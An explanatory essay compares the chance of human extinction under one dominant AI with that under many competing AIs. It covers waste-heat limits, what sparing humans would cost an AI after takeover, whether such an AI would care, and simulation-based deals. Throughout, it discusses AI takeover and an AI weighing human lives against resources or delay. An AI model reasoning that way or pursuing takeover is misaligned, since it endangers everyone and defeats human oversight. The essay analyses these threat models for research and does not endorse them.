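# Is human extinction more likely with many competing AIs or with one dominant AI?

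## Which two worlds are being compared, and what counts as extinction?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most of the work that people do now, including running companies, building factories and designing the next AI systems. Researchers who study the dangers of such an economy often sort the possibilities by how many parties hold power. In a unipolar world, a single AI, or one party acting through its AI, holds effectively all power. Older writing often calls this a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term. In a multipolar world, several competing AIs, or organisations that AIs run, hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. People who have thought about this for years disagree over which world is more likely to end with the death of every human.

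The main worry about competing AIs is that none of them can slow down without falling behind. If one AI-run company leaves farmland alone and its rival paves it over for power plants, the rival grows faster. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Andrew Critch, centers on a story of this kind, in which automated companies trade with one another until people can no longer live on the planet. The main worry about a single AI is that human survival depends entirely on that one system's goals. A large group of AIs might include a few human-friendly ones, meaning AIs that will make substantial sacrifices to keep humans alive, and those few might be strong enough to protect the Earth. If a single ruling AI is indifferent to humans, there is no other AI that could protect them.

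### Where one ends and several begin

The strongest AI in the world still has rivals unless it has a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all the others together. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines this as having an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make, which would be very hard to achieve. He also describes two kinds of world with competing AIs. In his multipolar scenario, one AI could in principle win outright, but treaties or the AIs' checks on each other prevent it. In his "ecosystem" scenario, no AI can win outright, and the AIs depend on each other so heavily that nobody can switch the whole system off, much as nobody could now switch off the internet.

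Several plausible futures fall between the two definitions. For the question of whether industry will ruin the planet, a practical test is whether anyone can limit the total amount of industry on Earth and enforce that limit. Two armed blocs with no such agreement count as competing AIs, although two parties should find it easier to agree than two hundred would. A cartel of AIs with an enforceable cap on pollution behaves like a single AI on pollution, even if its members fight over everything else.

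Many copies of one model are the hardest case. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests that copies of a system may coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of humans can, so a million copies working towards one end might amount to one AI. Takahashi gives reasons for doubt. Signals cannot outrun light, and there are theorems in distributed computing to the effect that machines on an unreliable network cannot guarantee both that they all answer and that they all agree. Copies scattered around the planet therefore cannot react to a fast opponent as a single mind would. That could matter in a battle. It should matter much less for pollution, which builds up over years and leaves the copies plenty of time to confer. Different owners are more likely to divide them: one model working for forty companies, under forty sets of instructions,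 is for practical purposes forty competitors. (Whether a world of many AIs would stay that way is a separate matter.)

### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

Extinction means the death of every human. A disaster that killed 99.9% of the roughly eight billion people now alive would leave eight million, which by some estimates is more than lived on Earth when farming began, and their descendants might rebuild. Some of the literature uses a broader category. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), for example, uses "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans, and several of its scenarios leave some people alive. Showing that those scenarios would end in extinction requires a further argument that the survivors would die out too.

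Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. It can happen through a takeover, in which AIs seize effectively all power against humans' will, or through people handing over one decision after another until they have none left to make.

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, focuses on disempowerment. He fears that practically all humans could permanently lose power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or human institution rules it. He counts the permanent and unintended disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, which he defines, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.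 Under that definition, the catastrophe could happen with everybody still alive.

This definition is sensible for deciding what to prevent, but it is too broad for a question about extinction. Chimpanzees are disempowered and endangered, but they still exist. The number of AIs might not affect whether humans lose control but still greatly affect whether any humans survive afterwards, because survival depends on what the AIs then do with the planet.

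### How industry could kill people without anyone intending it

Side-effect extinction occurs when AI-run industry ruins what humans need to live, though nobody intends to kill them. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The definition excludes war. Critch and Tsimerman make much the same distinction, and add that an attack meant for some people that kills nearly everyone still counts as intentional.

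Loss of food is the most direct route to extinction. In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines also rises in some regions. Most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects within a few years of the world giving up farming.

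Critch's earlier essay adds drinking water and atmospheric oxygen to the list of things that people need and machines do not. Losing drinking water looks plausible, at least region by region, since industry already competes with farms and towns for it. Oxygen would run out slowly, because burning every known reserve of coal, oil and gas would use up well under 1% of it. An industry would have to be enormous, or use quite unusual chemistry, to remove enough oxygen to suffocate people.

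Earth could also lose its sunlight. An online explainer, *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, mentions an AI that captures all of the Sun's energy for its projects. It would probably do this with swarms of collectors orbiting the Sun, and any that passed between the Sun and the Earth would dim the light here. Losing 10% of sunlight would cool the planet by about 7 °C on the simplest physics, and losing all of it would freeze the planet.

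Heat is another possible cause of extinction. According to an article in Scientific American, ordinary climate change would not threaten extinction even if AI sped it up, because people would look for new places to live, as far as the poles if necessary. Greenhouse gases would have to be much more potent than carbon dioxide to make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Such gases exist, and industry can produce them in quantity. A large enough industry could make the Earth uninhabitable without them, because all the energy it uses ends up as heat.

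### Waste heat, worked through

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) describes how waste heat warms any planet with a growing technological species. Machines that run on nuclear or fossil energy release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel, and the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat into space.

Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, including the night side, that is a quarter as much, or 340. The Earth reflects about 30% and absorbs the rest, about 238 watts per square metre. Over a surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, this comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre. Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would therefore take about 60 times today's energy use, and six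 doublings would multiply that use by 64.

For the warming, Balbi and Lingam use the rule that a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If waste heat is a fraction *q* of absorbed sunlight, the temperature rises from T₀ to

T = T₀ × (1 + *q*)^¼

With T₀ at 288 kelvin (15 °C) and *q* at 0.01, the rise is 0.7 °C. Balbi and Lingam regard their formula as an underestimate because it leaves out feedbacks, the further changes in climate that warming causes. By the usual rule of thumb in climate science, which includes feedbacks, the same heat would eventually warm the Earth by just under 2 °C. For comparison, 1% of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases that humans have added so far trap about 2.7. Six doublings would add roughly as much climate change as humans have caused so far, which would be very bad for a lot of people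 but would not be extinction.

The next six doublings are different. Balbi and Lingam select three levels of warming from earlier research, and solving the formula for energy use gives the amount needed to reach each level.

| Warming (without feedbacks) | What earlier research expects | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
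| 0.7 °C | (the 1% example) | 1% | 60 | 6 |
| 6 °C | a possible global collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is swift | 9% | 500 | 9 |
| 12 °C | heat stress that makes large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals | 18% | 1,050 | 10 |
| 42 °C | a "moist greenhouse", in which the planet starts to lose its water | 72% | 4,300 | 12 |

With 12 °C of warming, people could presumably still live in the coldest regions if they could grow food there. With 42 °C, Earth's average surface temperature would be 57 °C, and nobody would survive for long outside a cooled shelter. So it would take about six doublings to go from a serious nuisance to an uninhabitable planet, and fewer with feedbacks.

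How long that takes depends on the rate of growth. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year over the industrial era, and at that pace twelve doublings take some 420 years. An economy in which machines build machines could grow much faster. On a podcast from Forethought, a research group, the physicist Damon Binder estimated that a self-replicating economy with free labour would double roughly once a year. If energy use kept pace with output, it would reach the 1% mark in six years and cause a moist greenhouse in twelve. Nobody has observed such an economy, and much of the growth might move into space before the Earth got so hot. Still, at that rate, any decision to limit the expansion would probably have to come within a few years of its start and remain in force.

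Solar power reduces the problem but does not remove it. Panels use sunlight that would reach the Earth anyway, and they heat the planet only because they are darker than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam show that for the same power the heating can fall to about 30% of the nuclear or fossil figure. But solar power needs a lot of land. Even before any losses in the atmosphere, panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 3.5% of the globe to supply the 1% example, which is slightly more than all the world's cropland. Three more doublings would need an area about the size of all the land on Earth. Some panels could go in deserts or on the sea, but after nine doublings an industry that runs on the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface competes with food production almost everywhere.

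### How deadly each world is, and how likely

This report compares the chance of extinction given a single dominant AI with the chance given competing AIs. How likely each world is to come about is a separate question, and the total risk of extinction depends on both. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein keep the two questions apart in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They first judge, tentatively, that many AIs would be safer, then model which outcome is more likely. They note that a reader who thinks a single AI would be safer can keep the model and reverse the paper's recommendations.

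Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% under a single AI and 30% under competing AIs. Suppose also that a single AI has a 40% chance of coming about and competing AIs have a 10% chance. In the remaining half of futures, AI never runs the economy, and for simplicity the risk there is zero. The single AI then contributes 8 percentage points of extinction risk (40% of 20%) and competing AIs contribute 3, for a total of 11%. Someone who looked only at those contributions would wrongly conclude that a single AI is deadlier, when its contribution is larger only because it is more likely to come about.

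The mistake matters for policy. A measure that moves 20 points of probability from the single AI to competing AIs would raise total risk from 11% to 13%. But if the measure also slowed AI down, only 10 of those points might go to competing AIs, with the other 10 going to the future where AI never runs the economy. Total risk would then fall from 11% to 10%, with the same conditional chances of extinction, even though the deadlier of the two AI worlds had become more likely.

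Published estimates rarely give separate chances of extinction for a world with one dominant AI and a world with many competing AIs. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. His figure combines both kinds of world and counts disempowerment as well as extinction, so it doesn't give the chance of extinction in either one.

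Even the right pair of numbers can mislead if the two worlds come about in different ways. For example, a single AI might emerge mostly when a careful international project builds it, and competing AIs mostly when companies race. The single AI would then look safer because it was built carefully, and readers could wrongly attribute that safety to its lack of rivals. A fair comparison assumes that the AIs in both worlds are built by the same methods and are equally likely to care about people, and varies only how many of them hold power.

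## What would it cost a single ruling AI to keep humans alive?

Suppose one AI already holds all effective power and wants to build as much industry as it can, first on Earth and then in space. Keeping humans alive would mean giving up some share of the resources it could eventually have. How large that share is and whether the AI would want to give it up are separate questions.

In a 2023 comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the gain would come from avoiding delay, since an AI that keeps the Earth livable has to hold back its industry for a while. Christiano guessed that this would slow it down by "more like a month than a year". He thinks the delay would be hours or days if AI became powerful as suddenly as Soares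 and his colleagues expect, though he finds that implausible.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gives similar numbers in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that it would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually be able to reach. He describes the notes as low-effort, and neither he nor Christiano shows how he estimated the length of the delay. It is easier to check how they convert that length into a share of resources lost.

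### Leaving the Earth its sunlight

Besides time, people need sunlight. An AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a "Dyson sphere") would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that this gap would let through about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

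The figure is simple to derive. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². With *R* at 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* at 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the share is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of the 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts the Sun emits. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. He says Arnault would refuse, since being able to afford something is no reason to buy it.

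Keeping humans alive would take as much as half a billionth of the AI's resources only if it never left the solar system. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that the part of the universe we could still affect contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Greenblatt treats even giving humans a whole star permanently as negligible, at far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the total. That half a billionth matters slightly more in the early years, when the Sun is the AI's only large source of power. But an economy that doubles once a year, as in Binder's estimate, would make up a loss of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in about a fiftieth of a second.

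People could also live on far less sunlight than the Earth receives. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts of food. Growing that food indoors would take a thousand times as much sunlight, or 800 terawatts, if solar panels turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity, lamps turn half of the electricity into light, and crops turn 1% of that light into food. This is about 0.5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and 2 × 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output.

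Soares mentions that an AI could also gain fuel by killing everything. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living matter on a square metre yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Even if that holds for the whole globe, the Sun gives off the total in less than a thousandth of a second. This supports Christiano's view that the gain is a rounding error compared with what the AI would lose through delay.

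### What a month of waiting costs

Delay costs an AI something because the universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Every year a few more galaxies move so far away that nothing leaving the Earth could ever catch up with them, even at the speed of light. Ord calculates that the region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where its galaxies are now, and that the radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

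3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 5 billion. One month therefore costs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, one part in 60 billion.

Christiano's range fits this well. A trillionth of the reachable universe corresponds to a delay of just under two days and a billionth to five years, so a delay of a month or a year falls between them. The conclusion also holds if the guesses about time are far off. If Christiano's month were a hundred months, the AI would still lose only about two billionths of the reachable universe.

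Slower spacecraft hardly change the result. A ship at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far, but its reach also shrinks a tenth as fast, so the proportion lost is the same. Ord finds that this holds down to about 2% of light speed. Below that, the result starts to depend on which galaxies are nearby.

In absolute terms, the losses from delay are enormous. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and three move out of reach each year, so a month's delay loses on average a quarter of a galaxy, which is more than ten billion stars. Ord argues, here and in his earlier book *The precipice* (2020), that a civilisation deciding when to set out should go by the relative loss. An AI might weigh the losses differently, depending on its goals.

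All this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that this is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, his limits might not apply, and the loss from waiting would have to come from something slower, such as stars burning out. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives an older estimate that doesn't depend on the edge of the reachable universe. He reasons that because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that estimate, a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future's value, and a month's delay less than 8 × 10⁻¹¹. He was writing about what humans should do, but the arithmetic is the same for anyone who wants to settle the universe and is in no hurry.

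### Preserving the Earth, building shelters or copying minds

The length of the delay depends on what the AI preserves. Of the three options Greenblatt ranks, preserving the Earth would cause the longest delay, because the AI would have to do more of its building in space. He thinks this delay would be less than three years, and probably less than one.

The AI would give up less if it let the oceans boil and kept people in shelters. In a reply to a commenter, Greenblatt suggests that the AI might expand at full speed until it has enough industry to build the shelters. It would then build them and move people in, pausing any other work that would kill people still outside. After that it would finish wrecking the planet. He thinks the delay would be less than a year and probably less than a month.

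Moving eight billion people in a month looks optimistic, since it would mean moving some 270 million a day, about twenty times as many as the world's airlines carry. Still, an AI with a much larger industry than ours might manage it, and it would only have to hold back while the remaining people were in danger. If the move delayed it by ten years, the loss would be two billionths.

The AI would use the fewest resources by keeping people only as uploads, which are working copies of their minds on a computer, made by scanning each brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Nobody can do this yet. In his notes, Greenblatt suggests that keeping people as uploads would take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, or even less. He later wrote in the comments that the main burden would be the time needed to collect and scan people before they die, which is probably comparable to the time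 needed to shelter them. If so, uploading everyone instead of sheltering them would save the AI very little.

Whether uploads count as survivors is disputed. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would still object after thinking it over. People in shelters are alive by anyone's definition, so the estimate for shelters is the safer one to use for extinction. It is also an upper limit, because an AI could prevent extinction by housing ten thousand people and letting everybody else die, which would barely slow it down. So even if an AI would have to give up very little to prevent extinction, any particular person has little assurance of surviving.

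### What would make humans more expensive

Impatience would raise the price most. The figures so far assume that the AI values a galaxy just as much whether it gets it now or in a billion years. Suppose instead that it discounts the future, so that a resource loses a fraction *r* of its value for each year that the AI has to wait. For short delays, the cost of waiting *t* years is then roughly

*t* × (*r* + 2 × 10⁻¹⁰)

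and any discount rate much above 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year swamps the loss of galaxies. The table compares a patient AI with one that discounts at 1% a year, which is low by the standards of human investors.

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Cost to a patient AI | Cost at a 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Christiano, if AI becomes powerful very suddenly | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.003% |
| 1 month | Christiano's own guess; Greenblatt's probable limit for shelters | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08% |
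| 1 year | Greenblatt's probable limit for preserving the Earth | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% |
| 3 years | Greenblatt's outer limit for preserving the Earth | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3% |

An AI that discounts the future at 1% a year loses 50 million times as much from a month's delay as a patient AI that plans for billions of years. Greenblatt considers impatience a problem once the AI loses more than about a millionth of what it values from a month's delay, which happens at a discount rate of just over 0.001% a year. So even a fairly patient AI could consider the delay needed to keep humans alive a significant loss.

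Greenblatt argues that an impatient AI has less to gain from taking over the world, especially if the takeover takes years, and is more likely to accept a deal with humans. Impatient AIs may therefore be rarer among those that end up ruling. But if one does rule, it would place almost no value on galaxies that take millions of years to reach. It would care about what it can get soon, which means the solar system, where Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets.

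An AI might also have goals specific to the Earth, such as Christiano's example of an AI that wants to turn the planet into a giant data centre. The number of stars elsewhere would be irrelevant to such an AI, and preserving the Earth as it is would mean giving up nearly everything it wants. Keeping humans in shelters would mean giving up much less. On the assumptions above about lamps and crops, feeding everyone would take about 0.5% of the Earth's sunlight, plus whatever space the shelters occupy. As a share of what the AI wants, that is still hundreds of millions of times more than a patient AI with goals for the whole universe would lose from a month's delay.

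The AI would depend on the Earth at first, because all its factories, mines and power plants are here, but this is less of an obstacle than it looks. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that it could make a very big difference whether the AI builds its solar collectors from the Earth or has to start with the Moon and Mercury. It probably would make a difference of some years, but in an economy that keeps doubling, a smaller start only delays the finish. Suppose that protecting the Earth forced the AI to begin its expansion into space with an eighth of the industry it could otherwise have had. It would need three more doublings to catch up. At one doubling a year, that would take three years, which is Greenblatt's outer limit. If each doubling in space took ten years, the delay would be thirty years and the AI would lose six billionths of everything it could otherwise gain, which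 is outside Christiano's range but still tiny. With the same delay, an impatient AI that discounts the future by 1% a year would lose about a quarter.

### Why a ruling AI can take its time

These losses are small only if nobody else takes what the AI leaves for later. If it waits a month before sending out its first probes, the expansion of the universe removes one part in 60 billion of the resources it could reach, and it can still reach the rest. Christiano notes that going a couple of days faster gains a society as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but can win one party to a conflict a much larger share. A ruling AI is in the position of the whole society, but it would not be if it had even one serious rival.

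Bostrom remarks that the larger the region one considers, the greater the chance that an alien civilisation will have settled part of it first. Such rivals could make the AI lose more by waiting, but only slightly more unless they are close. Suppose the AI and the aliens all expand at nearly the speed of light and would meet a billion light-years from here in every direction. If the AI starts a year late, they meet half a light-year closer to us, and the AI loses about 1.5 billionths of its territory.

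A more immediate concern for the AI is that people who have built one superintelligent AI might build another. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent it. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that giving every person several AI guards would not take much more energy than keeping that person alive.

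Guarding humans would probably take few of the AI's resources, but the remaining risk may still matter to it. For a patient AI, one chance in 5 billion of losing everything is as bad as a year's delay, and one chance in a billion is as bad as five years. If leaving humans alive added even a one-in-5-billion risk, that would be worse for the AI than Christiano's month of waiting. The AI could reduce the risk by keeping people in shelters without computers or factories, where they would be much easier to guard than eight billion people living freely on a preserved Earth.

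## Would a single ruling AI care enough to pay that cost?

A patient ruling AI that waited a month for the sake of humans would lose something like one part in 60 billion of its resources. Nobody in this debate doubts that it could spare that much, but people disagree about whether it would have any reason to.

Soares starts with an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. He argues that it can use the energy of both the Earth and the Sun, so it won't ignore the Earth just because the Sun offers so much more, as people often hope. It will burn the living matter on Earth if doing so yields more energy than it requires. It will also take the sunlight, which will kill people even if the AI never touches them.

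Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by comparing such an AI to Bernard Arnault. He uses the comparison only against the claim that AIs with no concern for us will leave us alone because the solar system is large. Arnault wouldn't hand over $77 just because he could afford to. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could make only about 2.2 billion purchases, far fewer than the number of things he could spend $77 on. The comparison doesn't rule out an AI that wants humans to live, and Yudkowsky agrees that such an AI could easily keep them alive.

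Horse numbers collapsed when cars arrived, and Soares says the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them. He takes this as a warning, since we don't know how to make an AI enjoy having us. But the affection of a minority of people was enough to keep horses from going extinct.

### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano points out that a trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and that people give up far more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing strangers they don't much care about, and even to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks AIs will probably have a similar jumble of desires, because training is a messy way to form a mind. Humans would be an obvious subject for some of those desires, since they built the AI and dealt with it throughout its training. He finds it plausible that the chance of an AI caring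 a little is as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

His argument depends partly on how many desires an AI has. Suppose it has *n* separate desires, and each has a probability *p* of including some concern for weaker creatures that already exist. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand (an invented number), an AI with ten desires has a 1% chance of caring, one with a thousand desires has a 63% chance, and one with five thousand has a 99% chance. Nobody knows *p* or the number of desires for a real AI. The formula also holds only if the desires form independently. If training pushes them all in the same direction, an AI with a thousand desires may be hardly more likely to care than an AI with one.

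Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and they care a little about weaker creatures. Christiano thinks we would give those creatures more than a millionth of our resources, and he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will care a million times less. Training would put little pressure on an AI to lose a desire that takes only a trillionth of its resources. Developers also train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well, whereas human kindness evolved without anyone deliberately selecting for it.

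He does find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were still not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness is a serious handicap in enough of that training, the AI will eventually lose it.

When so little is at stake, a faint dislike of humans would decide the outcome as easily as a faint liking. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes adds that if small desires count, an AI might also have a small desire to improve the Earth in some way that kills everyone, such as saving its ecosystems. Greenblatt replies that an AI could drastically change the planet and still keep people alive somewhere with few resources. He thinks AIs are unlikely to want people dead for its own sake, and puts the chance of extinction from such motives after a takeover at about 4%.

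### Caring about the people who exist

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up concern for humans just because the idea appears in its training data. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book, they guess that picking up values so readily is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. Even if an AI ended up with a small desire for free people to get what they want, they expect its other desires to distort that one. People who love nature might still, given the power, get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that was fond of humans might similarly want to change us.

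Soares thinks it is moderately likely that an AI will care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. If the AI then replaces us with an optimised version, he counts that as killing us. That seems right if the AI kills everybody and then builds the substitutes. If it gradually alters living people and their children, the result could be horrible, but it is much less clear that humans would have gone extinct.

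If Anyone Builds It lists several ways in which slight concern could go wrong, as illustrations and not as predictions. They do not all end in extinction:

- The AI grants every wish, and humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction.
- It counts all forms of life as people, nearly equally, and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Humans might or might not have a place in it.
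- It digitises everyone's brain and leaves the copies in a simulation, where some of them become permanent dictators. Whether anyone has survived depends on whether a copy counts.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. People stay alive, but they never get to outgrow those values.

The list is good evidence that slight concern might not lead to a future anyone would want. It is weaker evidence for extinction, because keeping people alive is much easier than giving them a good life. Christiano argues that someone acting out of kindness will normally try something else on finding that the people they are trying to help consider the help no better than murder. Soares said that his exchange with Christiano had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep humans and warp them rather than kill them.

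### A share of resources or a weak preference?

The most technical part of the dispute is about what it means to care slightly. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. Unless they also want variety, they buy only peaches rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still kill everyone because it values what it could do with another galaxy more.

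Greenblatt replies that this is only a slight preference. By slight caring, he means that the AI will actually give up around a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to keep humans alive, even after it learns how much it could do with those resources.

The difference can be put in symbols. Let *R* be everything the AI could eventually have, and let *c* be the share of it that the AI loses by sparing humans. An AI with a weak preference values human survival at some fixed amount *v*, and spares humans only if

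*v* > *c* × *R*

An AI that cares in Greenblatt's sense is willing to give up some share *s*, and spares humans if

*s* > *c*

Suppose the first AI values human survival as much as a thousand stars. Waiting a month would lose it a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars, so it doesn't wait. Suppose the second AI will give up a billionth of what it could have. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, it would give up 20, which is 80 times what it would lose in a month, so it waits. If neither AI could ever leave the solar system, sparing us would take only half a billionth of one star. The first AI values us at far more than that, and the second would give up a billionth of the star, so both would spare us. A larger universe therefore makes the first AI more dangerous but doesn't change how the second treats us.

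Another commenter shows how large the absolute amounts can look. He estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ calculations per second, and that a person would need about eight tonnes of matter to live in minimal comfort. Keeping one person alive for one second would then mean forgoing 10³⁹ calculations, as many as all of today's computers could do in three billion years. But eight tonnes each for eight billion people is only 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Sun's mass. Both figures are correct on his assumptions, and an AI could base its decision on either.

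Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cares purely about how matter ends up arranged would not care about keeping existing humans alive. But he thinks people show that minds can work differently, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A critic in the comments objects that this is just the human failure to grasp large numbers, and that a superintelligence with the same failing would be much less capable. The refusal could instead come from a rule against killing. Someone who refuses to kill a stranger for a million dollars will usually refuse ten million as well, even though they understand the difference between the two sums. An AI could have a similar rule. We can still only guess whether training produces such rules and whether they survive once the AI can rewrite itself.

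Even an AI that sets aside resources for small causes may have a great many of them. If it reserves a thousandth of all resources for such causes and divides that equally among 100 million of them, each gets 10⁻¹¹ of the total, which is less than the 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ lost to a month's delay.

### Payment from outside

An AI that cares nothing for humans might still spare them if another party gave it something in return. Greenblatt suggests that this party could be aliens the AI meets later. It could also be someone the AI never meets, through acausal trade, a deal in which two sides cannot communicate and each acts on its prediction of what the other will do.

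David Matolcsi (2024) turns this into a plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose a civilisation like ours builds an AI that shares its values, and settles a large part of the universe. The civilisation then runs many simulations of worlds that are about to build powerful AI, realistic enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over. If the AI in a simulation alters itself so that it will never harm humans, the civilisation rewards it with ten real planets. If it harms them, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at best a computer to run on. An AI that takes over our world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations or in the real world.

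If the AI thinks it is in such a simulation with probability *p*, and sparing humans costs it one planet in the real world, it gains by sparing them when

10*p* > 1 − *p*

or when *p* is more than 1 in 11, about 9%. Matolcsi recognises that the real cost is likely to be delay, which comes to whole galaxies. The payers would then have to offer more, and he thinks enough people would support spending up to one part in ten million of their resources on it. He would still pay two planets to an AI that killed many people but permanently left some of them alive and free, so his offer rewards preventing extinction as well as preventing deaths.

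Matolcsi quotes three objections from Soares. The first is that worlds in which humans succeed may be too rare to compensate AIs in the others. Soares imagines that success requires 75 coin tosses to all come up heads, which has a chance of about 1 in 4 × 10²². Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach, so even if the successful worlds offered everything they had, it would be worth roughly one star to an AI in a world where humans failed. Matolcsi doubts that our chances are anywhere near that low. He adds that the offers could come from any civilisation broadly like ours, including one whose history diverged from ours two centuries ago.

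Soares also objects that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer the AI, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. This is a problem for trade between worlds that never interact, but Matolcsi's simulators can learn what the AI wants by watching it. Finally, Soares expects successful humans to have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi answers that a small minority could provide enough, and that he intends to be part of it.

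Matolcsi acknowledges a weakness in the plan: the AI may not take the idea of a simulation seriously. It would have to give up something real for a reward from people it has never seen, and do so before it is clever enough to check. There may also be other simulators who want something else.

Aliens that the AI meets in person are more plausible buyers, but they may not want living people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record the contents of our brains and sell the recordings to aliens later, which it could do even if it killed everyone. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks recordings would also appeal to the widest range of buyers. Greenblatt, however, expects that those who pay to save humans would mostly want to give humans what they want, which for many people means staying physically alive.

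### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combines these possibilities into a chain of probabilities, all of which assume that AIs have already taken over.

| Step | His guess | Chance that most people survive industrial expansion |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, from its own concern or from outside payment | 85% | |
| A slight motive is not enough | 20% | 68%, which he rounds to 70% |
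| Some AIs have a strong motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources (30% likely) | lowers the 20% to 15% | 72% |
| Some AIs don't want to expand quickly | a small improvement | about 75% |

That leaves a 25% chance that a large fraction of people die because of industrial expansion. He puts the chance that everyone dies this way at 15%, which is included in the 25%. (His overall figure for extinction is higher because takeover itself can kill people.)

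All the inputs are guesses. Greenblatt says he ran out of time to discuss the reasons for expecting a motive, and he doesn't explain how he gets from 25% to 15%. The 15% matches the probability he gives to the AI having no motive at all, and he believes that an AI with full power and no motive would leave nobody alive. If that is how he got the 15%, most of the AIs whose motive is too weak must still leave some survivors.

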